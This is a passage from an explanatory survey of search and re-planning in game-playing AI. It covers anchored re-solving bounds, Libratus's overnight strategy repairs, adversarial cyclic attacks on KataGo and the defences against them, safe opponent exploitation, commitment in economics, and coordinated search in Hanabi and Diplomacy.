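Here π<sub>1</sub><sup>M</sup> and π<sub>2</sub><sup>M</sup> are the two players' reference strategies, η is the weight of the penalty, and π<sub>1</sub><sup>η</sup> and π<sub>2</sub><sup>η</sup> are the equilibrium strategies of the game with the penalty. ε is the exploitability of the reference strategies, summed over both players.

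The bound holds because either player could return to the reference and incur no penalty. In equilibrium, each player's penalty is therefore no larger than what they gain by moving away from it. These gains add up to at most ε, the total the two players could gain by playing best responses to the references. If the references are close to an equilibrium, ε is small and the strategies stay near them.

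The second bound concerns the exploitability of the new strategies, again added over both players:

exploitability(π<sup>η</sup>) ≤ ε + ‖R‖ √(4ε/η),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the largest payoff in the game, whether a win or a loss.

Suppose the reference strategies have an exploitability of ε = 0.02, the largest payoff is 1 and the penalty weight is η = 2. The first bound limits the total KL divergence to 0.01, which would let one player change the probability of heads in a coin toss from 50% to about 57%. The second bound gives

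0.02 + 1 × √(4 × 0.02 / 2) = 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22.

The theorem therefore allows the new strategies to be 11 times as exploitable as the old ones. With η = 0.2, the weight Kubicek and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit would be 0.65. To guarantee that exploitability no more than doubles, η would have to be 200, and a player could then move only from 50% heads to about 50.7%.

The second bound is especially loose when the penalty is weak. It grows without limit as η approaches zero. But if the references give every action some probability, the solution's actual exploitability falls towards zero, because the penalised game becomes almost the same as the original. Jacob and colleagues similarly prove that a smaller weight guarantees a closer approximation to equilibrium in their method.

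All of this assumes that the program solves the whole game, with both players free to adjust. Unsafe re-solving keeps the opponent's earlier moves fixed, so a weaker penalty moves the program toward a best response to those moves instead of toward equilibrium. The second bound then limits exploitability only within the subgame. In the coin-matching example, a weight of 0.2 improves Player 1's result in the subgame from 0.667 to 0.677, but raises the strategy's exploitability in the whole game from 0 to 0.20.

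Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge that exploitability can exceed the bound in this way. They expect the danger to be smaller with a strong blueprint, which usually leaves little to gain in any one subgame. The proofs also concern strategies that describe a player's choices for the whole game together, whereas the networks in their experiments set probabilities one decision at a time.

### Results with trained networks

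Kubicek and colleagues first tested the coin-matching game and rock-paper-scissors, starting from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02. With a fixed reference, unsafe re-solving stayed near the blueprint. When the reference followed the new policy, as it does in ordinary training, the policy drifted to an exploitable best response. In rock-paper-scissors, weakening the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference also brought the policy closer to that best response.

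They then re-solved at every decision in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. For each game they used three blueprints, taken from near the start, the middle and the end of training. All the methods improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and the resolving gadget improved them most. In Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget slightly worsened the strongest blueprints, even with extra time.

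In larger games, the researchers could only test the re-planning program in matches against blueprints. At each decision, they gave the blueprint the same extra time as the re-planning program, which it used to continue its ordinary training from the start of the game. The two sides also came from separate training runs, so the re-planning program could not benefit from knowing its opponent's exact policy. It won more than 80% of games in Battleship.

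The longer searches all did better than the single-step search, which gained little in Battleship. Unsafe re-solving with a fixed reference often beat the gadget in these matches, although the gadget had produced less exploitable play when the blueprint was weak. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that their gadget learns more slowly because it scales down each update by the probability that the opponent enters the subgame. More search time helped the methods that considered every hidden state consistent with public information, but seemed to hurt the one that considered only states consistent with the program's own observations.

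### What anchoring and gadgets each guarantee

Anchoring limits how much a policy changes, while a correctly solved gadget game keeps the policy's exploitability at or below the blueprint's. In the coin-matching game, the gadget would make Player 1 keep choosing heads exactly two thirds of the time, because any increase would help an opponent who chose tails and any decrease would help one who chose heads. The anchored policy could choose heads 77% of the time and stay within its distance limit.

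The gadget would keep Player 1 just as closely to a poor blueprint, such as choosing heads half the time. Solving the whole game with a weak penalty would bring Player 1 close to choosing heads two thirds of the time, but re-solving is meant to avoid that computation in large games.

A limit on distance from the original policy applies more widely than the gadget's guarantee. Jacob and colleagues prove such a limit for games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. Kubicek and colleagues' limit on policy change also holds when the program considers only the hidden states consistent with its own observations, a setting where a gadget needs further restrictions to be safe. Their own gadget does not strictly have the guarantee, because it uses a network's estimate of what the opponent earns when both sides follow the blueprint instead of the opponent's true best-response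 value. They chose this estimate because earlier work found it less conservative and better in practice.

### Why the program forgets each game

Neither guarantee covers what happens if a program keeps its changes for later games. Ataraxos adjusts only the probabilities for its current move and leaves its network's weights unchanged, so nothing carries over. Kubicek and colleagues change the weights. Because a network uses the same weights in every position, training it on one subgame can alter its play in others, even those that the training never sampled. In early experiments, training on one subgame seemed to affect play in others and make the program worse overall.

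Kubicek and colleagues therefore restored the blueprint's weights after every game, so their program starts each game with the same policy. Within a game, the updated weights carry over from one decision to the next. They leave open how to keep what a program learns in one game without damaging its play elsewhere.

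## Can opponents learn to beat an agent that never changes?

When a program restores its original policy after every game, whatever an opponent learns about it in one game remains true in the next. Pim Niemeijer had only 20 games to look for a weakness in Ataraxos. An opponent with more time, or with a copy of the program, can keep trying strategies until one works.

In poker, luck slows such an opponent down. Given limit hold'em's standard deviation of five big blinds per hand, a player who relies on results alone can be 95% confident of an advantage of 50 mbb/h only after about

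(1.64 × 5 / 0.05)² ≈ 26,900 hands,

which takes 11 days at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. If the program changed so much every night that old results became useless, the player would have only 2,400 hands to go on, and could confirm only an advantage of at least 167 mbb/h.

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game can safely stay fixed, because its guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows every probability in it. Cepheus plays limit hold'em with a policy very close to an equilibrium, and an opponent who studied it indefinitely would still win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. Repeated attempts can help an opponent find the best response to a fixed policy, but they can't raise the average amount that response wins, which is called the policy's exploitability. The risk of keeping a policy fixed therefore depends on its exploitability. In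 larger games nobody can calculate this amount, and developers may first learn of a weakness when an opponent uses it.

### Libratus's overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed its blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes it had stored. Its four professional opponents had 20 days to look for bet sizes that Libratus rounded badly, and $120,000 of the prize money depended on how well each did.

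Every night, Libratus's self-improver examined the first-round bets that the professionals had made that day and picked three to add to the blueprint, favouring those they had used often and those far from any stored amount. Brown and Sandholm chose three because their computers could solve about that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus used the new strategy from then on for that bet and others close to it. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that these repairs took about 3 million core-hours, half as many as the original blueprint and about as many as all the re-solving during play.

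The professionals' bets determined which parts of its strategy Libratus improved, but not how it would play there. The self-improver computed equilibrium play for the situations that followed each new bet instead of looking for mistakes in how these four people played, so its improvements worked against any opponent. A professional could have wasted a night's computation by making odd bets and then abandoning them, but Libratus would have lost only the chance to make a more useful improvement.

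One version of the computation was risky because it left out the opponent's option of making the standard bet, and so assumed that the opponent would always bet the new amount. Libratus used the resulting strategy only if the opponent bet that amount most of the time.

Scheduled updating of this kind is a third option beside fixed play and live re-planning. A program can spend all night on an update, and its developers can check the result before anyone plays against it. But opponents can keep exploiting a weakness until the next update. Libratus could have re-solved immediately after an unfamiliar first-round bet, but so much of the hand remained that it would have had to group similar hands together. The blueprint did not do this in the first two rounds, so waiting until morning gave a better answer.

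Libratus also had a way of making itself harder to study that involved no learning. The first time it re-solved in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%, so the professionals kept facing new amounts. It is impossible to tell from the match how much either technique contributed, because Libratus used both throughout.

### An attack on a frozen Go program

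Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to probe Go AIs for weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Both players can see the whole board, so hidden information causes no difficulties.

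Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. KataGo runs a new search before every move, but the released version doesn't learn between games.

The attackers could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. They trained a second network, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. A program that learns by playing itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo that did not search, and moved on to stronger versions whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

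The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

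When they repeated the training against the patched program, they found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the results of this cyclic attack against the unpatched KataGo.

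| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move and was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. Its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

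Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, when it searched 100,000 positions per move. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. An attacker could therefore develop a method on a program that anyone can download and use it on one that outsiders can't inspect.

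KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo found weaknesses that years of ordinary games against strong players had not exposed.

### Why searching longer did not solve the problem

KataGo's search cannot follow most continuations to the end of the game, so it relies on the network's estimate of who is winning where it stops. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, every continuation that ends before the capture gets a good score. Searching thousands more of these continuations only adds more wrong estimates to the average. The search corrects the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

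Looking further ahead quickly requires far more computation. A search that considered three moves at every turn could look seven moves ahead with 4,096 positions and 14 moves ahead with 10 million, so doubling the depth would take more than 2,400 times as many positions. KataGo's search is more selective and follows promising lines further, but the computation it needs grows in a similar way. This is consistent with the adversary's win rate falling so slowly. Anchoring the search to KataGo's original policy would not help much either, because that policy comes from the same network and is even more vulnerable to the trap without search.

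The network may have learned the mistake by playing itself. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines this kind of training in Connect Four and Chomp, two small games in which researchers can calculate the correct result of every position. Players sometimes won from losing positions because their opponents failed to take advantage. The program learns to evaluate positions from these results, so it can overrate a position that neither side knows how to attack. The paper presents this as a case study of two games, and the mistake in Go may also have other causes.

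### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing a ring of stones, though in a slightly different way.

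Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new version of the attack each round. In the second, they trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They did this because KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

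| Defence | Win rate of an adversary trained against it | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024, with newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, another new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096. These win rates, like the poker attackers' winnings, are only lower bounds, so they do not rank the defences reliably.

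Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to set up a recapture of one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo searching 512 positions and became much less effective against longer searches. The mistake plays out in only a few moves, so a modest search can reach its consequences, while a ring of stones may take much longer to capture.

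Libratus was also updated in response to attacks, but its gaps were easier to repair. They lay between stored bet sizes, and a solution for one size works reasonably well for others nearby. The self-improver also solved each new branch against every reply the opponent might make. KataGo learned from examples, and what it learned about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to others that people see as nearly the same. Libratus also faced a milder test, since it played four people over 20 days rather than an adversary trained on a copy of the program.

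Frequent updates might still give the defender an advantage. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or updating the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness. The second approach would limit how long an attacker could work on the same target, but the developers would have to detect the attempts, and someone with a private copy could keep practising unseen.

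According to the project's log, KataGo also began switching its training games to transformers in August 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient. But strength in ordinary games is poor evidence of resistance to the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable to it. There appears to be no published test of the new networks against the attack, so whether they share the weakness is unknown.

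People can also adjust to KataGo without finding a blind spot. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. After losing the first game heavily, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the last game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights, the news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and Shin was protecting a lead, so the match is better evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength than about its worst case.

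Attackers need a different goal when an agent's job is to cooperate. If two players score by collecting coins together, an adversary can reduce the agent's score to zero by refusing to collect any, but this reveals no mistake by the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trains attackers to avoid this self-sabotage, and these attackers still found weaknesses in fixed policies. One agent relied on players always moving around each other clockwise, and got stuck with a partner who did not.

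### Adapting to a particular opponent

Unlike KataGo, which searches without adapting to its opponent, the network described in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) adapts without searching more. It plays two small poker games and can read the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It won more from weak opponents, including some whose strategies it had not met in training, when it could see the record than when the researchers hid it. It also adjusted its play against strong opponents. However, the opponents followed hand-written strategies, and a real opponent may behave differently once the program has adapted.

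An opponent can even fake a weakness. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might play the equilibrium strategy for 100 rounds while it counts its opponent's choices, then always play the best reply to the running totals. The opponent plays rock in the first 100 rounds and loses nothing on average. The program then switches to paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. After *n* rounds of scissors, paper scores 100 − *n* against the totals and rock scores *n*, so the program keeps playing paper until *n* reaches 50. By then it has lost 50 points.

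In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed limiting this danger with a restricted Nash response. The program computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which its opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything. At *p* = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the prediction. Johanson and colleagues prove that for values in between, no other strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the predicted opponent.

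The earlier player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The restricted Nash response changes in two steps as the program gives this prediction more weight.

| Trust in the prediction (*p*) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain if the prediction is right | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
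| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the maximum gain while risking a third of the maximum loss. It never plays scissors, which loses to rock, but it plays enough rock to win some rounds against an opponent who switches to scissors. Against the opponent who faked a weakness, it would have lost about 17 points over the 50 rounds of scissors instead of 50. The best value of *p* depends on how far the program can trust its evidence, and a deceptive opponent will try to make that evidence convincing.

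Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the total loss instead. Their program risks only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes, so its expected result over the whole series never falls below the value of the game. It keeps a running budget that starts at zero. In each round, it plays the most profitable strategy whose worst-case loss fits within the budget, then adjusts the budget by the amount that strategy was expected to win or lose against the opponent's actual choice.

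In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this budget never grows, because no choice loses on average to the equilibrium strategy. The program therefore never departs from equilibrium, and faking a weakness achieves nothing. The budget can grow if the game has a fourth option, forfeiting, which always loses a point. If the opponent forfeits once, the program has a budget of one point and can risk playing paper with certainty for a round. If the opponent was setting a trap and plays scissors, it wins back only the point it gave up by forfeiting. The program's budget returns to zero, and it goes back to equilibrium. If the opponent plays rock instead, the budget rises to two points and the program can continue.

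The budget has to be based on expected winnings, because actual winnings include luck. A program that wins its first round of rock-paper-scissors with the equilibrium strategy has received no gift. If it then risked the point it won, a good opponent would take it. If it lost the first round, it would have nothing to risk and no way to make up the loss. It would win the first round a third of the time, so it would lose a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

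Both methods require the worst-case loss of each strategy they consider, and safe exploitation also requires the value of the game. Programs can calculate these figures for small games but can only estimate them for full no-limit hold'em, where an underestimate would let a program risk more than its opponent had given it. That helps explain why Libratus used its opponents' bets to repair its own strategy and mostly did not try to exploit theirs.

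## When does it pay to be bound to a plan that others rely on?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent can gain by fixing its policy in advance, where other people can see it, if they base their actions on what they expect it to do. It may lose that gain if it stays free to re-plan. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by announcing an equilibrium strategy, but gains nothing either, because the opponent wants only to hold down the player's winnings.

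### Committing before others choose

Conitzer and Sandholm show this with a small game in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). A leader chooses up or down, and a follower chooses left or right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play up, because it earns one point more than down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader earns 2.

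Now suppose the leader can commit to down before the follower chooses. The follower then does better by playing right, and the leader earns 3. Down is the leader's worse choice in either column, but committing to it leads the follower to choose right, where the leader earns more.

A random policy does better still. If the leader plays down with probability *p*, the follower earns *p* by playing right and 1 − *p* by playing left, so right is better whenever *p* is above one half. The leader then earns

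4(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 4 − *p*,

which grows as *p* falls towards one half. At exactly one half the follower has no preference, and the leader earns 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Playing down 51% of the time removes the tie and still earns 3.49. Conitzer and Sandholm's method for larger two-player games follows the same steps. For each reply the follower might make, it finds the leader's best policy among those that make that reply optimal, and then it picks the best of these policies.

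The commitment works only if the leader cannot reconsider. Once the follower has settled on right, the leader earns 4 from up and 3 from down, so a leader who can re-plan will switch to up. A follower who expects the switch plays left, and the leader is back to earning 2. The leader earns at least one point less by being free to re-plan, even though its calculation is correct each time.

The follower also has to know the policy. It can learn little from a single past action if the leader chooses among actions with equal probability, so it needs either the probabilities or a long record of the leader's actions.

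*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the same pattern in government policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the defences become worth their cost, and a government free to reconsider will pay for them. People foresee this, so they build. A binding rule against paying for defences would have deterred them and avoided the expense.

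Economists call a plan like the government's time-inconsistent. It was the best plan at the start, but solving the same problem again later gives a different answer. Kydland and Prescott argue that this can happen even when policymakers share the public's goals and know exactly what effects their actions will have. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics gives tax rates and monetary policy as further examples. Unsafe re-solving in poker has a related flaw because it also takes earlier moves as given.

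### When circumstances can change

A binding commitment can be harmful if something unexpected happens. Suppose that in a fraction *q* of games, an emergency lowers the leader's score for playing down by 10 points, and the leader learns of it just before acting. The table compares three arrangements.

| Leader's arrangement | Average payoff | If *q* = 5% | If *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to re-plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |
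| Always plays down | 3 − 10*q* | 2.50 | 1 |
| Plays down except in a proven emergency | 3 + *q* | 3.05 | 3.20 |

An unconditional commitment beats full freedom only if emergencies occur in fewer than 10% of games. A commitment with an exception for emergencies beats both, but the follower must be able to check that the emergency is real. If only the leader can see it, the leader gains a point in each ordinary game by falsely declaring an emergency, and a follower who realises this will play left.

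Over many games, a limit on how often the leader plays up could replace the need to prove each emergency. The follower prefers right as long as the leader plays up less than half the time. A rule that allowed the leader to play up in 49% of games would therefore keep the follower on the right, provided the follower couldn't tell which games these would be. The leader could use some of the allowance for emergencies, though somebody would have to count how often the leader played up.

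*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a similar trade-off within one person. The person decides today how much freedom to leave their future self, who will know more about what they need but will also be tempted to overspend. A wider range of choices lets the future self respond to new information but protects less against temptation. The paper finds that the best range always includes a minimum level of saving, though the person does not have to fix the exact amount in advance.

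The best arrangement may also penalize some of the permitted choices. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that destroys some of the person's money, in cases where Amador and colleagues had ruled this out.

An agent arranging the trip to Lyon could divide its choices in the same way. The hosts have planned their day around the arrival time, and the employer has budgeted for a certain cost, but neither is relying on a particular train. The agent could commit to the arrival time and a spending limit, and re-plan the rest.

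### How conventions give moves their meaning

Partners who share a goal have no reason to exploit a change of plan, but they can misunderstand it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, a team builds a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. With two players, each holds five cards that only the other can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or playing a 5 recovers a token. A team that makes three wrong plays scores nothing.

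Hanabi's eight hint tokens are too few to describe every card, so good teams give their moves extra meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that players communicate through the same actions that advance the game.

Suppose the team has already played the red 1 and red 2, and one player points out a single red card in the other's hand. Two of the eight remaining red cards are 3s, so if no other red card is visible, this one has a 25% chance of being playable. But if the team has agreed that a colour hint about a single card means "play it", the holder can be certain that it is a 3. If a player's partner discards instead of giving this hint, the player can also conclude that they hold no card the partner could have pointed out in this way.

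Now suppose the partner re-plans and gives the same hint to warn instead that the card is the only red 5 and must be kept. The holder follows the convention and plays it, so the team loses the card and uses up one of its three mistakes.

Both players have to know the convention, the player giving the hint has to know that the holder knows it, and the holder has to know that the hint was given with this in mind. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses Hanabi to show how much depends on what players know about each other's knowledge. In one of its three-player examples, an action leads one player to play her card 1 and the next to play her card 2.

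### Search by one player

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways for a Hanabi team to depart from its blueprint without losing this shared understanding. In the simpler one, a single player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint.

The searching player keeps a list of the hands it might hold. Whenever a partner moves, it removes every hand for which a partner following the blueprint would have acted differently. On its own turn, it samples hands from the list and, for each possible action, simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It then takes the action with the highest average score, but only if that beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points.

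This protects the team from the mistake with the red 5. The simulated partner interprets every hint by the convention, as the real one does, so the search shows that the hint would cause a wrong play, and the player rejects it. The searching player can leave the blueprint safely because it can predict exactly how its partners will react.

Lerer and colleagues prove that the search cannot do much worse than the blueprint if the player simulates enough games:

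*V*<sub>search</sub> − *V*<sub>blueprint</sub> ≥ −2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*,

where *V* is the average score, *T* the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |*A*| the number of actions and *N* the number of simulations per move. The proof changes one decision at a time. With perfect estimates, the action chosen by the search is at least as good as the blueprint's if everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, and searching again on a later turn cannot undo that gain. The right-hand side allows for errors in the estimates.

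The bound is far too loose to be useful at realistic settings. For a game of 60 turns with 20 possible actions, 25 points at stake and 10,000 simulations per move, it allows a loss of 600 points. Reducing this to a tenth of a point would take 360 billion simulations per move. The measured scores are better evidence, and the table gives them for two-player Hanabi, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets.

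| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, written by hand | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Lerer and colleagues' own trained network | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD, the best earlier program | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

With one player searching, the hand-written program overtook the best earlier program playing without search.

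### Search by several players

The guarantee fails if both players search independently. Each interprets the other's moves as if they came from the blueprint, so it rules out hands that it may itself be holding. Sometimes no possible hands remain, so Lerer and colleagues had to add some uncertainty about the partner's policy before they could run the test. With SmartBot as the blueprint, and each player free to depart from it for any estimated gain, the average score fell from 22.99 to about 14.

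Much of the damage disappeared when players departed from the blueprint only for an estimated gain of at least 0.2 points. The team then scored up to 24.18, well above the blueprint's score but slightly below the 24.21 it achieved with one player searching. Each departure misleads the partner, and a small expected gain doesn't make up for that.

In joint search, the players avoid the problem by reproducing one another's calculations. They agree beforehand on the blueprint, the search procedure and the random numbers the search will use. After one player searches and moves, the other works out which hands would have led to that move. Because it can't see its own cards, it has to repeat the search for every hand it might hold. At the start of a two-player game, there are nearly 10 million possible hands.

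The players therefore set a limit on how many hands they will check. If there are too many, they can wait until later hints and plays rule some out. Until they finish checking, only the player whose search is still unchecked may search again, and the other follows the blueprint. Because the number of hands to check depends only on public information, both players always know who is searching.

With a limit of 10,000 hands, the SmartBot team searched on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one player could search. Its average score rose from 24.21 to 24.48, but it needed about 1,200 times as many simulations, and a game took around 90 core-hours instead of two.

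Even this search changes one move at a time and assumes play follows the blueprint afterwards, so it can miss improvements that need both players to change together, such as a new meaning for a hint. According to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), planning one move for each player this way would require comparing about 20<sup>20</sup> joint policies. The paper's method instead retrains the team's network during play, taking 180 seconds per move. It outscored Lerer and colleagues' searches, especially in a harder version of the game with only two hint tokens.

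The Stratego program Ataraxos also has a Hanabi version, in which all players can search without reproducing one another's calculations. Sokota and colleagues tested it with different numbers of searching players, over 10,000 games for each combination.

| Team size | Nobody searches | One player searches | Everyone searches | Perfect games, nobody searching | Perfect games, everyone searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
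| 2 | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.78 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.68 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.01 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

The average score rose with each additional searching player for every team size. The first searching player contributed more than half of the total gain. In the five-player game, the fifth added only 0.017 points, which could be due to chance.

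Lerer and colleagues' team played very badly when its players searched independently and departed from the blueprint for any gain, yet independent search helped Ataraxos. This is probably because Ataraxos anchors its search to the policy its partners expect, which fits the earlier proof about partners who re-plan simultaneously in small steps. Another possible reason is that Ataraxos uses a trained network to infer its hidden cards, which may handle a surprising move better than a strict process of elimination. No published test distinguishes between the two explanations.

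Dou dizhu gives weaker evidence that search helps partners coordinate. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants, the two players who team up against the landlord. In games against the policy without search, search improved the peasants' average score by 0.120 and the landlord's by 0.095. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.037, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

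### Partners who have not agreed on a policy

The players in each of these Hanabi teams share a blueprint. *The Hanabi Challenge* treats playing with unknown partners, after only a few games together, as a separate problem. Lerer and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume perfect knowledge of one's partners for self-driving cars from a single company or robots working together in a factory, but they leave open how well their search would work with an imperfect model of a partner.

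A program playing with people can use their usual behaviour in place of an agreed blueprint. Jacob and colleagues trained a Hanabi network to imitate the players in about 236,000 two-player games from an online site. They then ran Lerer and colleagues' single-player search with a penalty for departing from this network's play. People sometimes make moves that the network never would, which could again leave the search with no possible hands. Jacob and colleagues therefore replaced exact elimination with a second network that estimates the hidden cards. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation network and scored much higher when playing with itself.

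Search can make a program more human-like, because strong players look ahead too. In chess, Jacob and colleagues started from a network that predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding a short search that was kept close to the network's predictions raised this to 54.3%. Several search settings both predicted human moves better and played better than the network alone, and some of these won more than 90% of games against it. When the search could move too far from the network's predictions, it predicted human moves worse than the network did.

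Diplomacy tests this in a game that combines cooperation and competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, then reveal them all at once. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player can rarely win without such help. Jacob and colleagues used the version without negotiation, in which players must infer one another's intentions from their orders.

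On each turn, their program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a network trained on human games. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn, penalizing every player for departing from the human-like policy. The table shows how one copy of the program scored against six copies of the imitation network. A program of equal strength would score 14.3%.

| Penalty weight | Average score |
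|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and played better. With a weight of 0.001, it was stronger than the search without a penalty and also predicted human orders about 6% better. Programs that had learned mainly by playing themselves were much worse at prediction. One got 29.1% of human orders right, and another, which had started from a human-like policy, got 37.8%.

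The penalty probably adds strength because the program has to predict the next moves of six other players, and the penalty keeps those predictions close to the players' habits. Without it, the search predicts that they will play the equilibrium it has just computed, which people may never have considered.

However, the test in the table favours this approach because the six opponents play the same policy that the search uses as its anchor. When Jacob and colleagues instead drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, the anchored search scored 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty scored 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the advantage could be due to chance. Neither program has a guarantee against a group of opponents who adapt to it, and neither does Pluribus in six-player poker.

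*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applied the same kind of penalty during both training and play, and tested the resulting program against people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the program each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. The players had not agreed on any conventions with the program beforehand, but it had learned theirs from records of human games. A partner whose habits are missing from the training data would be a harder test.

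## When should a language-model agent revise its plan?
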